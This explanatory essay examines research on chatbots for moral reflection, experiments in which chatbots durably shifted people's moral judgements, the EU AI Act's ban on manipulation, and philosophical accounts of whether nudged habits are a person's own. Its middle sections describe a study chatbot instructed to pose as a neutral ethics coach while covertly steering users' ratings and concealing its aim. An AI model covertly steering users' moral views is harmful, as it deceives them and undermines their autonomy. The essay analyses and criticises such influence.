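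A chatbot can moderate people's views without asking questions. The Social Science Research Council summarises two experiments in which 1,035 American adults discussed polarised topics with a chatbot. One version argued firmly against their views, and another argued against them while accepting other positions and asking questions. People who talked to either version ended up with less extreme views than people who chatted about something non-political. The version that asked questions also made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them and more willing to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Since contradiction can also moderate people's views, moderation is weak evidence that they have learned to examine their own beliefs.

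### Groups with an AI member

Moral education often happens in groups, where students have to answer each other. The best evidence on adding an AI to these groups comes from *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, a study in which 217 university students had ten minutes to discuss how to program a driverless car. The car could protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random. Some groups had three students. Others had two students and GPT-5, which acted as either a supportive teammate or a contrarian.

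Two coders, who agreed closely, counted how many of the students' claims came with a reason or a qualification. The average share was 86% with the supportive AI, 77% with the contrarian one and 76% in the all-human groups. The supportive AI's advantage was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

Afterwards, each student chose again and explained the choice alone, which was a modest test of unaided performance. The improvement did not clearly carry over. The groups did not reliably differ on a computer measure of how many moral concerns students brought together. About a fifth of students changed their decision, but the AI had no detectable effect on whether they did. A ten-minute conversation may be too short to expect more, but the result shows the risk of judging what people have learned from how they talk while the AI is there.

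The researchers also hid that one member was an AI, and only about a quarter of the students noticed. Hiding this was useful for the experiment, and the researchers told everyone at the end. A school that taught ethics this way would fail the condition of weak transparency.

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering students from a South Korean university into groups of three. They added three AI members to each group, one focused on care, one on duty and one on practical results. Another AI chaired the discussion. The researchers were open with the students about using AI. The students imagined they were designing a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, and had to work out who might be affected and what could go wrong.

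The students' ratings of their own ethical awareness and reasoning rose by 1.43 and 1.28 standard deviations. These gains are much larger than Mahjabin and Baten's, but they are weaker evidence because the study had no control group and students rated statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions" just after spending an hour identifying such consequences.

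The student interviews are more informative. One student said that while looking for solutions, they wondered whether their ideas would satisfy the AI that spoke for marginalised people. This is the kind of habit a moral educator hopes for, if it lasts. Others complained that the AI members agreed with nearly everything, so the students never had to defend their views. Students rated their human classmates higher than the AI members for contribution, variety and influence.

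Yet the students preferred to question the AIs. Each student could address three AI members or two classmates, so about 60% of questions would have gone to the AIs if students had no preference. The actual share was 80% (59 of 74). Students explained that questioning a classmate might seem confrontational. This makes the AI comfortable to practise with, but it could also let people avoid the hardest part, which is questioning another person. For example, the user who suspects her colleague may become very good at asking a chatbot about fairness and still not dare to ask him about the taxis.

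Lakshmi, Thakare and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with younger pupils. In *Unpacking student engagement with everyday ethics in GenAI mediated dialogue*, 23 children aged 10 and 11 in India talked to chatbots that answered according to each child's own values. The children took moral positions and applied them to friends and family, but 173 of their 431 messages were greetings, practical remarks or nonsense. The study shows that children can hold such conversations, but it can't show whether they learn from them because it had no comparison group or later test.

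### Measuring moral skill

Very few of these researchers tested whether people could use what they had learned:

| Study | New cases | Performance without the chatbot | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Tarvirdians and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Mahjabin and Baten | No | Self-ratings, up to two weeks later | No |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Opinions on other issues, with little change | Opinions after a month, with mixed results | Donations |
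| *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* | No | Written reasons on the same case, with no clear difference | No |
| Seo and colleagues | No | Self-ratings on the same day | No |

Even the entries for the Stanford experiments are more about opinions than skill. Someone might learn to consider the other side of every question without changing her mind about voter identification, so the lack of change on other issues could hide a real improvement in skill.

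A fairer test would measure how well people reason about a new case, whatever conclusion they reach. A month after their last conversation, participants could write about the copied essay without any AI. Readers who did not know which chatbot each person had used would then judge whether the writer had noticed everyone with something at stake, got the facts right, and answered the best objection to her own view. These readers should disagree with one another about politics and morality, since otherwise they might mistake agreement with their own views for good reasoning.

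Researchers would need a separate test of conduct. They could reimburse participants for self-reported travel costs while knowing what the journeys actually cost. If people who had used the Socratic chatbot claimed more honestly than people who had chatted about cats and dogs, that would be the first good sign that the chatbot's questions had changed their behaviour.

A delayed test is practical. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, participants judged dilemmas again two weeks later without the chatbot. However, the chatbots in that study promoted a moral theory instead of asking people to examine their own.

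## Chatbots that shift moral judgements for weeks

In April 2026, two research groups reported that conversations with a chatbot had changed people's moral judgements, and that much of the change remained two weeks later. Most of the chatbots built for reflection have shown less than that. But neither group was trying to make anyone morally better, and their chatbots pushed people in opposite directions.

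### A chatbot for rules and a chatbot for consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued as a deontologist, who thinks some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other argued as a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall.

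In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. They had about 49 exchanges each, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time without a chatbot.

Someone might approve of harming one person to save several because he cares how many people survive, or because harming people doesn't bother him much. Counting approvals can't separate these motives, so Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013.

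The method needs two kinds of dilemma. In the ten "incongruent" ones, a harmful act has the best outcome, so a utilitarian accepts it and a deontologist rejects it. An example might be killing a hostage to save five other people. In the ten "congruent" ones, a similar act achieves too little to justify the harm, so both reject it, as they would if killing the hostage saved only five cars.

Let U be the probability that a person judges by outcomes. If she doesn't, let D be the probability that she rejects the act because it is harmful. She will reject a congruent act for either reason, but an incongruent act only for the second:

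P(reject congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, which then gives D:

U = P(reject congruent) − P(reject incongruent)

D = P(reject incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Here are two invented people, Ada and Ben:

| | Congruent acts rejected | Incongruent acts rejected | U | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ada | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |
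| Ben | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 |

Ada and Ben both accept six of the ten incongruent acts, so a simple count would rate them as equally utilitarian. But Ben also accepts four acts that do more harm than good. Ada cares more than Ben does about both outcomes and not harming people.

The method cannot distinguish people who reject all 20 acts because they believe in moral rules from people who reject them because they just like saying no. Both score 0 for U and 1 for D, the highest possible deontological score. The method also cannot calculate D for a perfect utilitarian, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues left out one such person in the first experiment and four in the second.

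### What lasted for two weeks

The average scores in the first experiment are below. They appear to be standardised, so that zero is the average over all three sessions and one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
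| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no clear effect on the other. Two weeks after the discussions, people still had about 70% of the deontological gain and 80% of the utilitarian one. Over that time, the difference between the two groups fell from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations in deontological inclination and from 0.98 to 0.73 in utilitarian inclination.

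Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian change is more stable, because only the deontological score fell significantly during those two weeks. However, the two scores fell by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16), and the researchers do not report a direct comparison of the declines.

This experiment had no control group, such as people who talked to a neutral chatbot or judged the dilemmas three times alone. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so repeating the task can't explain why the two groups' judgements moved apart, but it is unclear how far either group would have moved without a chatbot. About a fifth of the original 160 participants did not complete all three sessions.

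Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalised the arguments rather than just going along with them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that participants changed their answers, because the final session used the same 20 dilemmas and participants may have remembered their earlier decisions.

### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment did use new questions, but without a delay. It had 274 American participants in three groups. Two groups discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot, and a control group judged them alone. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with them and how likely they were to vote for them. The policies included free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the use of torture on terrorists.

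Compared with the control group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and, unlike in the first experiment, 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. Since the control group had no chatbot, some of these differences could come from spending longer on each dilemma or from discussing it. But extra time and discussion cannot be the main explanation, because the two chatbots had opposite effects.

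The deontological chatbot also appeared to make people less supportive of the policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much it affected policy ratings by changing people's deontological inclination. This indirect effect was negative for agreement with ten of the policies and for voting on all 11. It was largest for abortion, at about half a point on the seven-point scale, and some of the smaller effects were barely distinguishable from zero. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

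Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that utilitarians can disagree about what a policy will achieve, while people who worry about breaking moral rules are wary of endorsing change. That may be right, but the design allows a more mundane explanation. A deontologist rejects the harmful act in all 20 dilemmas, whereas a utilitarian rejects ten and accepts ten. So the deontological chatbot gave people a long series of reasons to say no, and they may have kept saying no when they went straight on to a list of proposals, all of them new laws. Otherwise, it is odd that the same moral inclination would count against both torturing suspects and banning guns. Lyu and colleagues could have checked this by wording half of the proposals as repeals of existing laws.

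Even so, neither chatbot had mentioned any of the policies. If the result holds up, discussing imaginary hostages with a chatbot can affect how people would vote, and they would have little reason to suspect the connection.

### An ethics coach with a hidden direction

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had no moral theory. Yue Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23, and asked them to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

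After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same event again. Four of these conversations were about the event being rated, and the other four were about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

The moral chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral ethics coach while subtly influencing the participant's rating. It had to lower first ratings above 5, raise those below 5, and pick a direction at random for those of exactly 5. It was never to tell the participant which way it was pushing.

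Suppose two people used the chatbot to talk about the padded expense claims. One thinks the colleague's behaviour is outrageous and rates it 8. The chatbot would ask her about the pressure he was under and whether he could pay the money back. The other thinks everybody does it and rates it 3. The chatbot would ask him about the duties of an employee, the people harmed and what the colleague could have done instead. Every question might be good, and each person would probably think the chatbot had been fair.

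The average ratings for the 47 people who came back after two weeks were as follows:

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pushed towards a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

All 47 people had rated at least one event high enough for the chatbot to push them towards leniency. It also pushed 26 of them towards strictness, so the larger shift, towards strictness, was measured in the smaller sample. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

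People's views about punishment changed much less. They shifted slightly straight after the conversations, but that shift had gone two weeks later, and a rise in the stricter direction appeared only at the follow-up. A participant might come to think slightly worse of the manager without wanting him punished differently.

### Ratings that would have moved anyway

The rule for choosing a direction can make a statistical effect called regression to the mean look like persuasion. Ratings are a little erratic, and an unusually high one is more likely to be followed by a lower one than by a higher one. Someone who usually gives the manager a 6 might give him an 8 on a bad day. The chatbot would then try to lower her rating, and if she gave him a 6 two weeks later, she would seem to have been persuaded. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle,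 which is where extreme ratings tend to move anyway.

The control conversations do not solve this in the main analysis, because that analysis averages high and low ratings together, so movements in opposite directions can cancel out. Teng and colleagues also calculated a "persuasion index", the change in a rating as a share of the first rating, which makes the problem worse. With the moral chatbot, a fall from 8 to 7 counts as (8 − 7) ÷ 8 = 0.125, because the rating moved in the direction the chatbot was meant to push it. In the control condition, the same fall counts as (7 − 8) ÷ 8 = −0.125. The index would therefore show some persuasion even if the chatbot had no effect.

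In a further check, Teng and colleagues compared high ratings only with high control ratings, and low ratings only with low ones. Ratings changed immediately after conversations with the moral chatbot, but not after conversations with the harmless one. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect, though people could easily remember a number they had given five minutes earlier, which would keep the control ratings steady.

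The check is much less reassuring about whether the effect lasted two weeks. Control ratings that had started above 5 also fell significantly by the follow-up, without any moral conversation. Teng and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion, because the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not fall significantly further. But it also means that the gap between the two sets was narrowing. The important comparison is how far each set had moved from its starting point by the end, and the check measured only the change between the second and third ratings. In the stricter direction, it found no clear difference between the groups over that period.

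So Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence that the change lasted, because they chose the direction of persuasion at random rather than basing it on the participant's first answer. Teng and colleagues could have done the same by tossing a coin for each rating, so that the chatbot sometimes tried to make a harsh judgement harsher.

Teng and colleagues' claim that people were unaware of the influence is also uncertain. They infer it from participants rating the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but nobody seems to have asked participants whether they noticed an attempt to change their minds. A person can notice that a salesman is trying to persuade her and still find him pleasant. Rating the same event twice, with a conversation about it in between, may also have given some participants an idea of what the experiment was about.

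### Which of the chatbots manipulated people

The three conditions of manipulation, which concern alien criteria, weak transparency and easy resistibility, give different results for the two experiments.

Lyu and colleagues' chatbots clearly promoted alien criteria. Participants did not choose to become more utilitarian or more deontological, and the chatbot would have argued the same way whatever they valued. The influence was less clearly hidden. After a few dilemmas, an attentive participant would probably notice that the chatbot always came back to the number of people saved, even if she did not know the word "utilitarian". She could also disagree with it, and she gave her final judgement by herself. These chatbots fail one condition, as the honest vegetarian does, and they resemble one of Volkman and Gabriels' opinionated mentors, except that the user got only one mentor and did not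 pick it.

The ethics coach does worse. Its aim was to move a number, and it had no view of its own about the manager or the teacher that participants could have examined. They also had no realistic way to discover the aim, because even a very attentive user would have seen only sensible questions about her own case. The pattern appears only when you compare her conversation with that of someone who started from the opposite end. That is manipulation on any reasonable reading of the conditions, although the chatbot was polite and the effect was modest.

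Neither experiment tested whether participants could resist the influence, and an average shift cannot show how many did. To find out, researchers would have to tell some participants about the influence beforehand and ask them to resist it.

The coach's questions were much like those a Socratic assistant might ask, and its instructions gave the main goal as making the user's rating "more justified and more reflective". A designer could make the coach acceptable with two changes, perhaps without altering the questions. The coach would tell users that it was going to argue against whatever they had said, as a tutor does when playing devil's advocate, and it would no longer aim to change their ratings.

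### Lasting change in both directions

A lasting change in moral judgement is not necessarily an improvement, although a lesson that soon fades has not taught anybody much. Two weeks later, people who had used the utilitarian chatbot were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while those who had used the deontological one were less willing. If persistence alone made a change an enhancement, both groups would have improved, even though they moved in opposite directions on the same question.

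Both groups might have improved, because process dissociation treats the two inclinations as separate, and perhaps some people need to think more about consequences and others more about rules. A good teacher would treat Ben differently from Ada. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, without looking at what anyone needed, so someone who already cared too little about the hostage was as likely to get the utilitarian as the deontologist.

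The ethics coach did respond to each person, but only by pushing her towards the middle of the scale. Moderating someone's view of the manager does not necessarily improve it, any more than moderating their view of abortion would. A coach that pushed people away from the middle would presumably have made harsh judgements harsher, and designers could just as easily use the method to push people towards any other view, whether or not it was right.

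Lasting effects are therefore not enough to show that a moral assistant improves people's judgement, since a bad influence does more harm the longer it lasts. A user who reported her colleague because of a chatbot's leading questions may have time to reconsider if the effect fades within days. If the chatbot has left her with a lasting tendency to think the worst of people, she will bring that tendency to the next case too, and whether it is really her own is a separate question.

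### The possibility that the arguments were good

There is a serious case that nothing sinister happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. People heard arguments, thought about them and changed their minds. Utilitarianism and deontology have survived for centuries because both have strong arguments behind them, so someone who hears the case for one at length ought to find it more plausible. Two honest philosophy lecturers could persuade their students of opposite views without anyone accusing them of manipulation.

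The effect's two-week duration counts in favour of this view. If people were only obeying the chatbot, its influence should weaken once it was gone, whereas they would remember an argument they had understood. Teng and colleagues point out that when people merely conform to others' opinions, the effect typically disappears within about three days. They suspect that AI persuasion is unusually durable and find this alarming. But people can conform without hearing any argument, so a longer-lasting effect might just mean that reasons influence people for longer than peer pressure does.

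Lyu and colleagues give another reason why people may have considered the arguments fairly. People resist moral persuasion partly because they suspect the persuader of a hidden agenda. They tend to think a chatbot has none, so they may pay more attention to what it tells them. But the ethics coach did have a hidden agenda. If people are less guarded with chatbots because they assume nobody is using them to influence anyone, they will listen better to good arguments and also be easier to deceive.

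Neither experiment shows whether the participants understood the arguments, and Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that people can adopt a verdict without needing a reason for it. Even if every argument was sound, each participant heard only one side, whereas a utilitarian lecturer's students can usually hear a deontologist as well.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether people had been persuaded by a chatbot's reasons or had just adopted its verdict. They could have people who had talked to one chatbot talk to the other afterwards. Someone persuaded by reasons should be able to answer the second chatbot's objections, or explain why they had changed their mind again, while someone who had adopted a verdict would probably drop it for the next one. Researchers could also include a chatbot that argued badly for the same conclusions. If it changed people's judgements just as much,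 the quality of the arguments would not explain the change.

### Whether European law would forbid such a chatbot

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, but only if four conditions are all met. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The result must cause somebody significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission explains how it interprets each condition in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

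The experiments would be exempt because the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The guidelines mention studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as an example. So suppose a company sold the ethics coach to the public in Europe.

A coach with orders to conceal its direction would probably meet the condition about techniques, even if nobody intended harm. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about what the system is for and helps people evaluate what they hear. Such a coach is not open in that sense. The Commission also accepts that an influence can be manipulative when people are aware of it but cannot resist it, which is close to the condition of easy resistibility.

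Material distortion is more doubtful. The guidelines include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but only if those effects are substantial. Half a point on a nine-point scale may not be enough. A rating is also hardly a decision, though a user who reported her colleague because of the coach would have made a decision.

The main obstacle to applying the ban is the requirement of significant harm. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It does not list having one's moral views secretly altered. A chatbot that persuaded people that violence against a minority was acceptable would very likely fall under the ban. One that regularly led users to make false accusations at work might too, because harm to other people counts and losing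 a job is an economic harm. A chatbot that made people slightly more tolerant of nepotism would probably be legal.

The guidelines allow some manipulation for a good cause. For example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm. By the same reasoning, Article 5 would allow a moral assistant to secretly steer its users towards honesty, even though the assistant would fail the condition of weak transparency and so be manipulative in the philosophical sense.

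*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that significant harm will be difficult to prove even in much worse cases. It discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He was already in despair, so it would be hard to show that the chatbot caused his death. Krook worries most about harm that builds up over many conversations that each seem insignificant. Gradual moral influence builds up in the same way, and harm from it would be even harder to prove because the user may be happy with the person she has become.

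Some designers draw the line more strictly than the law does. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that encourages stroke patients to do their exercises. They would let it remind a patient of her own goal of a daily walk and ask if she wants to go now, but they consider it manipulation to tell her that she is failing her family if she skips her exercises. Their principles include transparency, leaving the user a real choice and keeping to her own goals, which together come close to the three conditions. They present the manipulative versions as excluded under the AI Act, but making a patient feel guilty about hand exercises would break Article 5 only if it was likely to cause significant harm.

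The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The guidelines came out the same month, but the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, points out in *Prohibited practices* that they are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

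In 2026 the EU amended the Act to make it simpler for companies to follow. The amendments kept the ban on manipulation and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, added a ninth prohibition, effective December 2026, on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August.

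Other rules fill only part of the gap. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it protects only the decisions people make as customers. It would apply if the coach talked someone into a subscription, but probably not if it talked her out of a moral conviction. The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Teng and colleagues' participants knew this throughout, but didn't know which way the chatbot was pushing them.

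## When a decision pattern learned through nudges is the user's own

Under the AI Act, a company that trains a habit into its users faces little legal risk unless the habit causes significant harm. A user may still want to know whether the habit is her own. Suppose the woman with the dishonest colleague has used a moral assistant for six months. Whenever she was about to blame somebody at work, it asked whether she had heard the other side. She now asks herself this before blaming a colleague, even when the assistant is off.

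She could have acquired the same habit in other ways. She might have asked for the prompts and seen every one. Her employer, wanting fewer complaints, might have paid for an assistant that words its questions so that she doubts herself without noticing. Surgeons might have installed the habit while she slept. Or she might have had it since childhood, because her father never let her accuse her brother without hearing him first. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these histories would stop the habit from being her own.

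### Wanting to be someone who pauses

For the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whether the pattern is the user's own depends on which of her motives she wants to act on. When she finds the taxi receipts, she wants to tell the whole office, but she also wants to hear her colleague out. Both are first-order desires, meaning desires to do something. If she also wants to be moved by her desire to hear him out, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider contrasts such a person with a "wanton", who does not care which desires move her.

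On this view, the prompts may have made her freer. Suppose that before she had the assistant, she often accused people in anger and hated being ruled by her temper. She was like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug but does not want to act on his craving. Now she acts on the desire she wants to act on.

Frankfurt also says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with his other attitudes, then as far as his responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025) quotes this in *Moral Responsibility* as a clear statement of the view he opposes. Frankfurt's view implies that if she wholeheartedly wants to be someone who pauses, the habit is as much hers after surgery as after six months of prompts.

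Frankfurt was less relaxed about this in an earlier passage. Course notes from Pomona College quote him as saying in 1971 that a person without free will may feel its lack when he realises that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". A woman who learned that surgeons had produced the match might well feel this, but one who had answered hundreds of open prompts would have less reason to, because she helped produce the match herself.

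The usual objection to Frankfurt is that manipulators can produce approval too. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, imagines discovering that somebody had recently brainwashed a criminal into thinking a terrible deed was the best thing to do. Many of us would say the criminal did not act freely, even if he wanted to be moved by his desire to do it.

The same thing could happen gradually to the woman at work. If the assistant praised her each time she paused, it may have trained her to approve of pausing as well as to pause. We could ask whether she approves of her approval, but the assistant might have shaped that too, so we would have to keep asking the same question at each higher level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this regress and points out that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it only means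 admitting that the desire is part of her, she could identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, she would have to disown some of her character, since most people plainly have some traits they do not much like.

### Where her approval came from

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) agrees that autonomous people identify with their motives, but adds the condition of procedural independence, which requires the process of identification to meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his explanation that no influence may make this process "in some way alien to the individual". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, the condition excludes manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning and internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance.

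The condition applies to her approval of the habit, not directly to how she got it. Suppose the surgeons installed only the pause, told her about it the next morning, and let her think it over as long as she liked. If she decided it suited her, she would seem to meet both of Dworkin's conditions. Conversely, open prompts could fail if constant praise had already determined what she would think of them. Dworkin had other objections to such surgery. Lara reports that he wanted methods of social influence to involve the person's participation and not to cause sudden breaks in her idea of herself.

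We cannot use procedural independence to identify manipulative nudges, because we have to know which nudges are manipulative before we can apply it. The three conditions of manipulation partly solve this problem. For example, they would count against approval that the employer produced by hidden wording. They are less helpful with "unacceptable social conditioning", since her father certainly conditioned her and few people would object to that. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions but are still not autonomous.

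### How the habit developed

The philosopher John Christman looks at the history of the motive itself. His main condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist a desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Christman also requires her reflection to be free of distorting influences.

The woman who asked for the prompts easily meets the main condition, because she watched the habit develop and went along with it. The woman whose employer paid for hidden wording didn't attend to how her habit was developing, so her case depends on what she would have done if she had. She would probably have objected to her employer making her doubt herself to keep complaints down.

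It is hard to be sure, because her answer might depend on whether she had just had a good meeting with her manager. Christman admits that chance events can affect hypothetical tests of this kind. He also accepts that someone can love playing the piano and hate the way she learned it. The woman might likewise resent her employer's method and be glad of the habit. In later work, he tries to deal with such cases by asking whether a person would feel alienated from the trait when she reflected on its history. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines this "non-alienation". Non-alienation is less demanding than approval, since she could find her caution slightly annoying and still recognise it as hers.

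But she may not know the history. After ten years, few people could say whether a habit came from an assistant, a parent or an embarrassing mistake. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that some conceptions of autonomy require more self-knowledge than most people ever achieve.

The philosopher Alfred Mele uses more drastic examples. In one, an exceptionally kind woman has worked hard to become kind, and manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight. Mele argues that she is not responsible for what she does the next morning. He proposes that people are not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

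- For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do it.
- They were responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which they did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values so that the action attracted them.
- Because of the change, they either cannot bring themselves to act otherwise or can do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave them.

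A habit of pausing could meet this description. The woman might once have kept quiet about a bullying manager, been ashamed of it, and spent years training herself to speak up at once. If surgeons then made her reluctant to accuse anyone, and she said nothing the next day when a colleague cheated, Mele would not hold her responsible for her silence.

The condition does not apply to nudges that work over six months, because they are not sudden. But it can only rule responsibility out, so the habit may still not be hers. In one of Mele's cases, manipulators give Mike, a badly behaved little boy, kind values while he sleeps, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. Mike is too young to have long-standing values, so the condition does not apply to him either, but Mele is still strongly disinclined to give him credit. His reasons are that Mike did not consent, that the new values are very different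 from the old ones, and that Mike would otherwise have had no chance of acting kindly. We can ask whether the same is true of an adult whose values changed slowly.

If the woman now approves of pausing, these philosophers' theories seem to have the following implications:

| How she acquired the habit | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompts that she chose | Hers | Hers, unless praise produced her approval | Hers | No objection |
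| Hidden wording over months | Hers | Hers only if her approval is independent | Hers only if she would not have resisted | His four-part condition does not apply |
| Surgery without consent | Hers | Hers only if her approval is independent | Probably not hers | Not responsible, if it reversed values she had built up |
| Her father's rule | Hers | Hers, unless the conditioning was unacceptable | Hers if she would not have resisted | No objection |

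Other philosophers think autonomy consists of competences, above all the ability to respond to reasons. On this view, where the user's habit came from matters less than whether she can tell when to pause. If she sees someone hit an intern, for example, she should step in without waiting to hear both sides. Mele's own example of Athena, a woman who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values, lends this view some support. Athena has no history, but she can shed any of her values, and Mele thinks that if such a being is possible, her values could be her own. A history therefore seems to matter mainly because it can damage a person's ability to question what she has learned.

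### Reaching reason through habit

Most people learn their first moral habits from somebody else. Aristotle thought we become just by doing just things, much as we learn a craft by practising it. But a just person also has to notice what a situation requires, feel appropriately about it and act for the right reason. She starts by forming habits and becomes fully just by developing practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular case calls for.

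The philosopher of education R. S. Peters saw a paradox in moral education. It is supposed to produce people who think for themselves, but small children cannot yet follow the reasons, so adults must start by drilling them in habits. He pictured reason as a palace that children must enter through a courtyard of habit and tradition. The paradox is less severe if adults give reasons along with the habits, as when a father tells his daughter why she must hear her brother out.

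Niker (2018), in *Policy-led Virtue Cultivation*, asks whether government nudges could form part of such an education. She distinguishes automatic-behavioural nudges, which only change what people do, from discernment-developing nudges, which help them notice reasons. A smaller plate makes a diner eat as a moderate person would, but whoever chose the plate noticed the reason to eat less for him. A red label on a ready meal draws his attention to the salt, and he still has to decide whether that matters more than the price. Niker thinks that only discernment-developing nudges can cultivate virtue, and that their role is limited.

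Asking whether she has heard the other side is a good candidate for a decision pattern that is the woman's own, because the question draws her attention to something she has overlooked. Hidden wording makes her less confident without showing her anything new about her colleague.

Emotions make it harder to tell whether a decision pattern is the user's own. Hedlin and Sunstein found that asking people to choose between green and ordinary energy led more of them to enrol in green energy than automatic enrolment did, and made them feel guiltier about refusing it. The guilt could be a way of noticing a moral reason they already accepted. But people can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, so a nudge that produces guilt does not necessarily improve their moral judgement.

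The virtue may also be limited to the setting in which it was learned. A shopper who has learned to avoid red labels may be no better at choosing food in a market without labels. Niker answers that practical wisdom lets people recognise that a new case is like an old one. That would solve the problem, but chatbots built to make users reflect have so far provided little evidence for it.

People may still learn something from a nudge that only changes their behaviour. Ivanković and Kudlek (2025), in *Nudges, norms and moral progress*, discuss Engelen and Nys's suggestion that people can learn from their successes as well as their mistakes. The woman might pause only because the assistant made her unsure, then ask and discover that her colleague had taken the taxis to visit a client. She would have learned why it is worth asking, which she would not learn if she dropped the matter.

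### Whether adults may be trained like children

Aristotle says that adults, like the young, must practise good habits, and he expected the law to ensure this. A designer might conclude that an assistant may train adults' habits as parents train their children's.

Parents have to start forming a child's habits before the child can choose them, whereas a designer can explain a habit to an adult and ask whether she wants it. An adult also has commitments that training might override. If she taught herself to speak up because she once failed to protect somebody, a machine that makes her hesitate undoes what she taught herself.

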